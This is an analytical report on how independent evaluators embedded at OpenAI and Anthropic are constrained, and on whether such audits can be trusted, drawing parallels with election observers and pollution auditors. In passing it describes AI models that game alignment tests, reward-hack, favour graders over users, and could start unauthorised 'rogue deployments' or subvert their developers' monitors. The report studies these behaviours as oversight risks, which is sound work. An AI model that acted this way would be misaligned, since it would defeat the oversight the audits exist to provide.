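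Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so other employees cannot raise a detailed concern with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

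OpenAI chose its largest reinforcement learning run for METR to assess, but METR would set its own priorities and decide which searches and experiments to carry out within the agreed access. It would look for misaligned behaviour (actions that conflict with what the developer intended), including cases that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed to another test of the monitors themselves, following a recent one.

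Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Its staff can read the raw reasoning of the models they examine, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can run some of their own tools and tests. Transluce will report publicly what further access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The pilot began only in early December, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

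Goodfire's researchers will use their company's software to analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models. They will mainly monitor training runs, find faults and help improve alignment. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

### What examiners may publish

In 2025, OpenAI had broad control over what its assessors published. That November, the company published excerpts from its contracts. One excerpt required an assessor to get written approval before publishing anything. It also made the output of unreleased models, the assessor's work product and the terms of the contract confidential. Another excerpt let researchers publish noncommercial work based on released models without approval, and it ended most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

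METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also needed review and approval by OpenAI's communications and legal teams before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would look only for confidential material, and says it did not change any conclusion or soften its tone because of the review. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Under such a clause, an assessor can be completely free in practice, but only as long as the developer chooses not to use its power.

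*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given up the power to block METR's conclusions. It can still require the removal of certain sensitive information. For the assessment METR published on November 5, Anthropic could require the removal of anything non-public. METR started that work before the September pledges, so the embedded team may have different terms.

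After Anthropic's redactions, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This was difficult because METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide. A committee of the British House of Commons later asked about the redactions. In a reply dated December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to provide the unredacted report. White repeated the company's concern about helping other developers and said the missing information was commercially very sensitive. White also accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

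At OpenAI, the embedded assessors write their own reports, and the company can ask for redactions and delays. Apollo plans one report on the incentives in training and another on evaluations, internal use and the detection of subversion. OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it may remove confidential information, including evidence, so a report may state a conclusion without all the evidence for it. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

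A separate rule covers what Apollo learns in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation" in the agreement) or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule could keep a casual mistake from being published as a finding, but it also prevents Apollo from relying on an employee's word alone, even when no document records what happened.

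Transluce may examine internal-only models but cannot publish results about them, so all of its public findings will concern released models. It controls the text of its report on those models, subject to OpenAI's requests to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

Transluce and Apollo Research can now tell the public about the conditions of their work. A year earlier, some of OpenAI's contracts had made such conditions confidential. Apollo calls this openness "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

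### What happens after a finding

OpenAI's principles for assessors give a developer time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers often follow a similar practice with software flaws, because publishing them at once could help attackers. The delay also means that a fault may already be fixed by the time an audit reports it.

If OpenAI and Transluce disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take a concern directly to the committee if the other steps are not enough. The committee will also receive the complete findings, so its members can compare them with the public report. Anthropic has not allowed the British parliamentary committee to make the same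 comparison with METR's report.

None of this gives an auditor the power to stop a release. Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. An auditor's main leverage is to publish, or to disclose that the developer prevented it from publishing.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have disclosed much less. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot early in 2026 and, like Anthropic and OpenAI, decided which non-public information METR could release. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not take part. None of the three appears to have announced an embedded team with published terms by December 5, 2026.

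All three joined the White House accord, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and so agreed in principle to external audits. The accord leaves them room to decide what those audits involve. That could change, because the White House is considering turning the voluntary framework into binding regulation.

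## Three views of what these audits are worth

The auditors have published many of the terms they work under, so people seldom argue about what the agreements contain and argue instead about what the audits are worth. Some critics think an auditor cannot check a company that is free to dismiss it. Auditors who signed the agreements tend to regard restricted access as real oversight at an early stage. The developers reply that no company could safely let outsiders see everything and publish whatever they liked. Each view resembles a theory about controlled elections, although the people who hold it are writing about AI companies.

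### An auditor that the company can dismiss

Gyges wrote on September 16, after Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators and a month before Anthropic announced the METR team. Gyges was therefore questioning METR's fitness for the job, which the later contract terms do not settle.

Gyges's most serious objection is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The accountant's managers would also need to be free of such ties, because they control the accountant's career. Gyges argues that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

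Money is another worry. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges does not suspect METR of reselling them, but points out that they are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Anthropic's investors. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to nonprofit work on AI, have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

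METR is also small. It told reporters it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that so few people could even record what Anthropic does, let alone check it.

Finally, METR works at Anthropic only with the company's consent. Gyges writes that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them "if they don't play nice". Gyges ranks this objection last, but it is probably the strongest, because METR could not answer it by hiring more people or finding new donors. METR's pilot with four developers early in 2026 had the same weakness. METR disclosed that any of the companies could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

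Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale is more concerned with how little OpenAI's assessors are allowed to examine. Conversations with employees matter, Von Arx told NPR, because they "help you find your blind spots". An auditor given a fixed set of records can investigate its own questions, but may never learn that the staff are worried about something else. According to Mowshowitz, former safety researchers at OpenAI also find the programme's conditions unacceptable.

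A narrow audit can find fault with a company but can seldom clear it. For example, Apollo Research is due to assess the claim that models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally. One clear case in the records that OpenAI supplies would refute that claim, but finding none there would not rule out a case elsewhere.

Gyges's argument resembles Svolik's theory of dictators and their allies, in which a council or legislature restrains the ruler only while its members can credibly threaten to rebel. METR's closest equivalent to that threat is publication. Von Arx's objection is closer to Schedler's chain of democratic conditions. If auditors cannot examine the areas where problems are likely, good terms elsewhere do not make up for it.

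METR's record is the best reply to Gyges. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it cannot remove. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. These rules limit direct influence but do little about friendships, and the gift rule, as METR states it, does not cover money from a developer's investors.

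The objection about staffing is only partly right. METR lists 27 technical staff, and a small team on site was enough for its November assessment because it had to answer only one question about Anthropic, not monitor the whole company. METR had more difficulty with a larger task, when it and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

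METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its modest first review of the company's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

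METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later and used much more non-public data from Anthropic. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. Unlike the company, though, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An auditor that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to raise the threshold. But METR agreed about the risk itself, so the disagreement did the company little harm. Neither review shows how Anthropic would treat an auditor that told it to hold back a model.

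### Partial access as a first step

Apollo Research defends embedding partly on the grounds that outsiders who test a finished model are too late to catch some of the worst failures. It warns that a misaligned model might start running inside the company without authorisation, or try to corrupt the training of its successor, long before anyone outside could test it. On this view, even a restricted team on site is better placed to find these failures than an unrestricted team outside.

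Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, also see practical advantages in having evaluators on site. These evaluators understand the context better and can more easily pursue unexpected results. If an incident occurs, they can investigate sooner because they already know the systems and have agreed on the terms of access. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had neither this knowledge nor agreed terms, and could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues consider the first pilots narrow and short, but still urge developers to start hosting evaluators now.

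Another argument rests on division of labour. A developer knows its own training runs better than outsiders do, but detecting scheming takes skills that building models does not. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators can gather those skills in one organisation and use them at several developers, since no company gains a commercial edge from being better at detection. This works only if outside assessment becomes normal practice rather than a favour from one cooperative company. An evaluator therefore has a reason to accept a disappointing first contract if it expects other developers to follow.

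Apollo Research could also point to its earlier work with OpenAI. The two organisations showed that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. Apollo cites this result as part of the groundwork for the pilot. Working closely with OpenAI did not prevent a finding that was unflattering to its training methods, at least in a research paper.

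Apollo and Transluce also kept the right to describe their restrictions in public. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and warns that embedded assessments cannot replace other kinds of public transparency.

Apollo has already used its freedom to complain. On December 4, less than three weeks after the pilot's announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo considered OpenAI's limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. Critics of the programme can quote Meinke, but the public learned of the problem from the auditor during the audit, which a company that fully controlled its auditor would presumably have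 prevented.

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible partners for valuable investigations when nobody was forcing it to. Even Goodfire, the assessor that looks most like a contractor, reportedly turned OpenAI down when OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. But Mowshowitz also says that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised. He hopes the pilot will lead to the employee-like access pledged in September, but fears that OpenAI is retreating from that pledge.

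The two verdicts are compatible because the programme is better than having no one inside but falls short of the pledge. Both comparisons are needed. If commentators praised a company for making a promise and again for delivering part of it, promises would become an easy way to get good publicity. If they looked only at broken promises, OpenAI would look worse than Google, Meta and xAI, which have announced no embedded team.

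The closest parallel is with elections in what Levitsky and Way call competitive authoritarian regimes. Opposition parties contest these unfair elections because they sometimes win, and because a campaign lets them say in public how the government has put them at a disadvantage. An auditor who accepts poor terms and publishes those terms is making a similar bet.

The bet has drawbacks, however. OpenAI could name four respected assessors on the day it announced the programme, before any of them had published a finding from it, and many people will remember the names better than the restrictions. Disclosing a restriction also doesn't remove it. If Apollo reports in the spring that it could not tell whether OpenAI's models subvert their developers, the report will be honest but the question will still be open, and OpenAI will have spent the months in between training new models.

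The claim that these audits are a first step is also hard to refute unless someone says what the next step should be. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would give evaluators whatever they asked for or a specific reason for refusing. A senior employee would answer for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months fall far short of that standard. If Transluce gets no more access in its next assessment than it had in the pilot, the case for patience will be much weaker.

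### Why developers want to keep some control

Anthropic will not publish everything that bears on safety, such as details of its computing and training, so it wants auditors to understand its systems nearly as well as it does and to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf. On this argument, control over publication makes deep access possible, because a company that expected an auditor to publish its training methods would show the auditor less.

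Safety can also be a reason for secrecy. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. White, who summarised these findings for the Commons committee, said that Anthropic broadly agreed with them. A detailed account of how the company achieved this acceleration could help its competitors do the same, so anyone who thinks AI research is already moving too fast has some reason to want Anthropic to keep those details secret.

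Evaluators who work inside a company are likely to come across secrets unrelated to their assignment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising them, seating them away from unrelated work, and limiting what they can take off site. They also mention a more self-interested concern, that evaluators may uncover improprieties that damage the company's reputation or create legal risks. Security is a better reason to have evaluators work on site than to restrict their access there, because developers can protect sensitive systems more easily in their own offices than when they open them to someone working remotely.

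OpenAI defends itself more by pointing to the newness of the field. It says that no standards for embedded evaluations exist and that it has opened the most important parts to assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, wrote that assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", chosen for their importance to current safety claims. NPR quoted her statement alongside the critics.

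The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, holds a similar view. It says the supply of outside assessors is still fairly new, and argues that they can complement a company's own safety processes but not replace them. Internal teams know their systems far better, while outsiders bring independent methods and specialist knowledge. The Forum thinks outside assessments are especially valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability or when a company tries a new kind of safeguard.

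Some confidentiality would be necessary even if developers had no commercial interests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also have secrets to protect. For example, if a developer saw an evaluator's test questions in advance, it could train a model on them, and the results would mean little.

Among theories of autocracy, Gandhi's account of legislatures comes closest to this position. In that account, a ruler is willing to let outside groups into the legislature to bargain because the ruler controls the setting. If developers behave similarly, demanding an audit they don't control at all might produce no audit, and the practical question would be how much a developer needs its auditors' approval.

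But the developers' reasons justify narrower powers than those they hold. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove anything non-public, which covers nearly everything an auditor learns inside a company. Charnock and colleagues would let developers redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 people, makes a similar demand. Protecting trade secrets also does not explain why OpenAI must approve which employees may speak freely with Apollo, since it can already remove secrets from Apollo's reports.

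Although the lack of standards is a fair excuse for early mistakes, it is a poor reason to let developers set the rules, because the first contracts are likely to become the model for later ones. OpenAI itself says it wants to help establish best practices for the industry.

The hardest problem for outsiders is that Anthropic has both a safety reason and a commercial reason for redacting METR's evidence, and the two support exactly the same redactions. Readers would have to see what Anthropic removed to know which reason mattered more. Hyde found the same difficulty with rules that exclude candidates.

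### Access is not evidence

Critics want more access, participating auditors hope it will grow, and developers limit it. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, challenges their shared assumption that access amounts to evidence. Brookings asks how to ensure that the results of this access are useful.

Russia's friendly election monitors had no trouble getting into the country, but their reports told outsiders little about the elections.

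Serious auditors have a different problem, which is that some of the risks have no settled methods of measurement. Developers report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game those tests. Even an evaluator with full access would face that difficulty. For this reason Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses about risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the new evidence as they can.

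Publishing the evidence would help rival developers, who learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents because sharing detailed information in private is socially and legally difficult. It would also let scientists outside the industry join the debate, and they have less to gain from fast progress than company employees do. Readers could use the evidence to judge the auditors. If auditors published only their verdicts, readers would struggle to tell a lenient auditor from a rigorous one, and a developer could more easily get away with hiring the lenient one.

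Two of METR's investigations suggest that giving an auditor more access does not always give readers more evidence. METR had poor access in its six-day investigation at OpenAI, but it published a detailed account with an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. Cotra believes that a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as its writers can. For the November assessment, METR saw far more at Anthropic, but could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Readers most need to see the evidence in such a case, because another expert might reasonably reach a different conclusion from it.

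Auditors differ on this point. Apollo Research has argued that an independent party can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which would support the developer's claim without exposing secrets. That could work for a precise claim with an agreed test, such as how much computing power a training run used, but it works badly when the conclusion depends on judgment, as most conclusions about loss of control still do. Making claims specific enough for evidence to refute, as Apollo prefers, is one way to make more questions precise and testable.

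The Brookings objection makes the simple version of all three positions harder to defend. An auditor with no ties to Anthropic would satisfy Gyges, but might have no better idea of what to measure. Longer visits to OpenAI would be progress only if the public reports also improved. Redactions do more harm than the developers usually acknowledge, because besides protecting the developer's secrets, they remove the information the public needs to judge the auditor.

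### Five disputed questions

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions, most of which evidence could help to answer.

1. Does choosing the examiner decide the verdict? Gyges thinks that METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. Mowshowitz approves of the assessors OpenAI chose, and METR has published conclusions that differ from Anthropic's.

2. Does watching one place move the trouble to another? Von Arx fears that a narrow scope will leave auditors blind to problems they did not know to ask about. OpenAI replies that it has opened the systems that matter most for its current safety claims.

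3. Can an unfavourable finding be published and change anything? Developers say that they remove secrets and not criticism. Sceptics doubt that a report without its main evidence, from an auditor with no power to stop a release, would alter a company's plans.

4. Do controlled checks become independent over time? Apollo and Transluce accepted restrictive terms partly in the hope of better ones. Gyges sees no reason to expect real independence while the company can end the arrangement.

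5. How far does a company resemble a regime? A developer has competitors and legitimate trade secrets, and it answers to laws that it did not write. If those differences matter enough, some of the controls that look suspicious in an autocracy may be ordinary prudence in a business.

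## Does choosing the examiner decide the verdict?

A developer could get a favourable audit by choosing a lenient auditor, or by making a serious auditor afraid of being replaced. There have been too few AI audits to tell how often either happens. There are far more cases among election observers and pollution auditors. In one Indian state, economists changed how factories got their auditors and measured the result.

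### Where lenient observers come from

Ten groups of observers watched Azerbaijan's parliamentary election in February 2020. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) concluded in a 42-page report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States called the election competitive, open and free in a ten-page report. Another regional organisation, GUAM, said the election had met the OSCE's standards.

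Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, measured how common such friendly observers have become. They identified 141 observer organisations in data on 1,067 national elections from 2000 to 2020, excluding long-established rich democracies. They define a low-quality monitor as one that is neither willing nor able to report fraud. Because willingness is hard to observe, they used two indirect measures. The first was whether an organisation had signed the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, which 107 of the 141 had not. The second was whether more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages. By the second measure, 113 organisations were low quality, including 14 that had signed the declaration. Reports by high-quality groups averaged 43 pages.

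Neither substitute directly measures whether a group approved a flawed election. A group that observed only one election may never have heard of the declaration, and a group that signed the declaration may ignore it. But the main results were similar with either substitute.

Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of these elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020. High-quality monitors attended a fairly stable number of elections, so the friendly groups did not displace them.

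Bush and colleagues found only limited support for the idea that the least democratic governments invite the most lenient observers. The link between democracy and low-quality monitors disappeared in several of their models, and partial democracies hosted such monitors more often than either the most autocratic or the most democratic countries. Ties to Russia, the main sponsor of these groups, were a better predictor. The estimated chance of hosting a low-quality monitor was 42% for an otherwise average country that exported nothing to Russia and 60% for one that sent a quarter of its exports there. The chance was about 58% for countries in regional organisations with mostly authoritarian members and 37% for countries in democratic ones, but that difference was less reliable once the models accounted for the organisations a country shared with Russia. These are all correlations, and trade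 with Russia may stand in for other kinds of influence.

In elections, the supply of lenient observers seems to have mattered at least as much as how much governments had to hide. Once a sponsor has created friendly observers, even governments with little to hide may invite them. South Africa, a democracy, has hosted observers from the Southern African Development Community, whose member states don't let it publish its final reports. The prediction that developers will prefer lenient auditors assumes that those with the most to hide will look for them, but a large developer or an industry association could also fund auditors and offer them to other companies. The auditors that Anthropic and OpenAI have named do not appear to come from such a source.

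Demand for lenient AI auditors may not have developed yet. Russia stepped up its support for friendly election monitors after the "colour revolutions" of the early 2000s, when people in several post-Soviet countries rose up against flawed elections that OSCE observers had condemned. By then, authoritarian governments had seen how much a bad report could harm them. No AI audit is known to have done comparable damage to a developer.

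### Why serious observers soften their verdicts

Even reputable observers sometimes endorse bad elections. Kelley (2009), in *D-Minus Elections*, studied 591 observer missions to find out why. After accounting as far as possible for the irregularities in each election, Kelley found that endorsement was also associated with other concerns, including fear of violence, a wish to encourage democracy, and the interests of the states or donors behind the mission.

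Much of this pressure comes from the observers' own side. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Election Monitoring* reports that the International Republican Institute, an American organisation, wanted to publish a quick count of Kenya's 2007 election but met opposition from the local United States embassy, which disliked the results. *Double standards* (Dodsworth, 2018) also links Western observers' reluctance to allege fraud to fear of violence and to their governments' strategic partnerships. The prediction that auditors will soften their verdicts to get another invitation is therefore too narrow. An AI evaluator might also hold back criticism to please a donor, or to avoid embarrassing a government that wants its AI industry to succeed.

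*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Kelley, 2012) compares types of observers using a wider dataset of 1,324 elections from 1975 to 2004, about a third of which had observers. It classes an organisation as high quality if it criticised at least half of the elections that other observers or the US State Department considered highly problematic. This standard is undemanding, but the elections observed by groups that met it were noticeably better.

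| Observers present | Elections in which power changed hands | Elections of acceptable quality |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 35% | 61% |
| Low quality | 15% | 49% |
| None | 12% | 48% |

High-quality observers probably didn't cause the whole difference, because a government that plans an honest election has less reason to keep them out. The more informative comparison is between the bottom two rows, where elections with lenient observers were hardly better than elections with none.

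Kelley also found that small nongovernmental groups criticised elections more freely than large regional organisations did, although the large ones had more money and better contacts. AI evaluators face a similar choice between independence and access.

Secrecy makes leniency harder to detect. *International Election Monitoring* (Kemp, 2012) recounts Kelley's attempts to obtain old observer reports. An employee of one organisation told Kelley over the phone that they had the report in hand, but "I am being told to tell you it does not exist."

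Kelley found many election observers who were too lenient but none who had invented claims of fraud. So when observers disagree, the harshest report is usually the most credible. This may not hold for AI audits, because there is no settled way to measure the danger and a sincere evaluator could overestimate it.

### The effect of a second opinion

A friendly verdict can help an incumbent without convincing everyone. *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a survey experiment in Turkey. In December 2022, the researchers asked 583 people recruited through Facebook advertisements to imagine a presidential election ten years in the future. One side won by one percentage point, and the loser alleged fraud. Some respondents read that both the OSCE and the Organization of Turkic States had criticised the election. Others read that one had criticised it and the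 other had approved it. The researchers chose the approving organisation at random so that neither organisation's reputation would explain the result.

Respondents who read about the disagreement were more likely to think the election was free and fair and less likely to support protests. They also showed less support for threats and vandalism, but those differences could have been due to chance. Only 14% of the sample supported Turkey's ruling party, so the results apply mainly to people outside its base.

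The same pattern appeared in real elections. Morrison and colleagues studied countries that were not liberal democracies between 1990 and 2012. For an otherwise average election with two observer groups, their model predicted about twelve protests, clashes or similar events in the following month if both groups condemned the election, and about two if one approved. But the effect may depend on the audience. The draft study *Blaming the Refs* found that approval from low-quality monitors did not restore Kenyans' opinion of a criticised election, but partly restored the opinion of elites in the United States.

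A developer that received a damaging audit could likewise commission a second one from a friendlier auditor, and many customers and legislators might conclude that the experts disagreed. They would have trouble telling whether the second auditor was lenient, because serious evaluators can also disagree honestly. If both auditors published their evidence, a third expert could compare the two audits.

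### The Gujarat experiment

Governments that invite friendly observers differ from other governments in many ways, so the effect of choosing the examiner is hard to isolate with election data. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) came closer in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, which reports an experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

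Since 1996, Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures air and water pollution. Normally the factory hires and pays the auditor. Factories under these rules paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

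The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
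- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the repeat readings.

To find out how honest the old system was, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of the other plants. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, and that 73% were in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking too good. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

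The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some misreporting continued. Auditors still placed 39% of plants in the narrow band for particulate matter, while the colleges found 14% there.

Pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it.

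Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them. Replacing dishonest firms with honest ones therefore cannot explain the improvement. This matters for the dispute about METR's character, because an organisation with the same staff and values may report differently under different terms. Replacing METR with an evaluator that had fewer friends at Anthropic might then achieve little if Anthropic could still choose and dismiss the evaluator.

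The experiment can't isolate the effect of random assignment, because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat readings would do little if a reputation for leniency still won auditors more business, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the measurements.

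AI developers choose their auditors, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. But METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it has no fee to lose. Gujarat also had two advantages that AI auditing lacks. Its regulator could shut a factory down, and its audits measured something repeatable. An engineer could repeat a sulphur dioxide reading and expect roughly the same number, whereas two experts can examine the same model and reasonably disagree about whether it would try to subvert its developer.

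### METR's pilot with four companies

The most direct evidence about AI auditors comes from METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, because METR explained how needing good relations with the companies had affected its work.

The pilot assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running autonomously inside a company without human knowledge or permission. METR examined the agents' means (what harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). It concluded that agents in the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

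METR first prepared a private report for each company. A week before publishing the public report, it sent the companies a draft and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, so METR controlled its conclusions, although each company could decide whether to release its own confidential evidence.

METR also let a company withdraw silently at any point before it had approved non-public information for the report. A government that refuses observers looks guilty, as Hyde argues, but a company that withdraws silently avoids that suspicion. A company could have left after seeing that the findings were going badly. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether another joined and withdrew.

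METR cites the silent exit as an example of how its reliance on "strong working relationships" shaped the pilot. That reliance also affected smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and mentioned them in the report only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

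This supports the prediction that auditors who need continued access will soften what they publish. Some examples are more serious than others. Any careful auditor would leave out a weak claim, so the omission would be biased only if METR kept equally weak claims that flattered the companies. Avoiding comparisons probably harmed readers more. A customer who learned that agents at four companies might start a rogue deployment could not use the report to choose the safest company. Election observers would leave a similar gap if they reported serious problems in four countries without making clear which government was worst.

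METR stands by its claims and conclusions, and its main conclusion was not one the companies would have used to promote themselves. It also warned readers that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Kelley had urged election observers to publish statements of their conflicts of interest. METR went further and gave examples of how its interests had affected its decisions, which a low-quality monitor would have little reason to do.

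The companies' later behaviour also counts against the prediction that they will admit only auditors who are unlikely to hurt them. Anthropic later gave METR an embedded team, and OpenAI chose METR as one of its assessors despite METR's unflattering evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a finding can embarrass a developer without doing it much harm, and a warning about the whole industry gives no developer an advantage over its rivals.

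### Friends, funders and consultancies

Personal relationships could influence auditors even if money did not. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The auditors in Gujarat became more honest when their incentives changed, so such ties are not always decisive. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant, whereas an embedded evaluator may work beside a developer's staff for months. Some of METR's staff already had friends in the industry.

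Rotation would limit these friendships. Gujarat's rules let an audit firm audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But each new auditor has to learn the client's systems, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for complicated audits.

Anthropic bars evaluators from holding its shares, but the rule doesn't cover evaluators' donors who have invested in the company, which is part of Gyges's complaint about METR. A donor's shares would affect a verdict only if the donor had some influence over the auditor, and the chain of grants Gyges describes doesn't show that any donor did.

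Some people also object to the same donors on political grounds. Coefficient Giving has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and gives high priority to catastrophic risks from AI. People who distrust the movement suspect that its evaluators will exaggerate those risks and help justify heavy regulation. Gyges has the opposite worry, that METR will be too kind to Anthropic. Both could be right, since an evaluator might overstate the danger of AI in general and still go easy on the company it trusts most. METR's pilot warned about the industry but didn't rank companies, which would fit both worries, but would fit ordinary caution about thin evidence equally well.

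Consultancies have fewer of these ties but are more exposed to commercial pressure. Accenture, which works with Anthropic, depends on client fees. Research on credit ratings that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that such pressure can influence judgments. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first plausibly had more business at stake.

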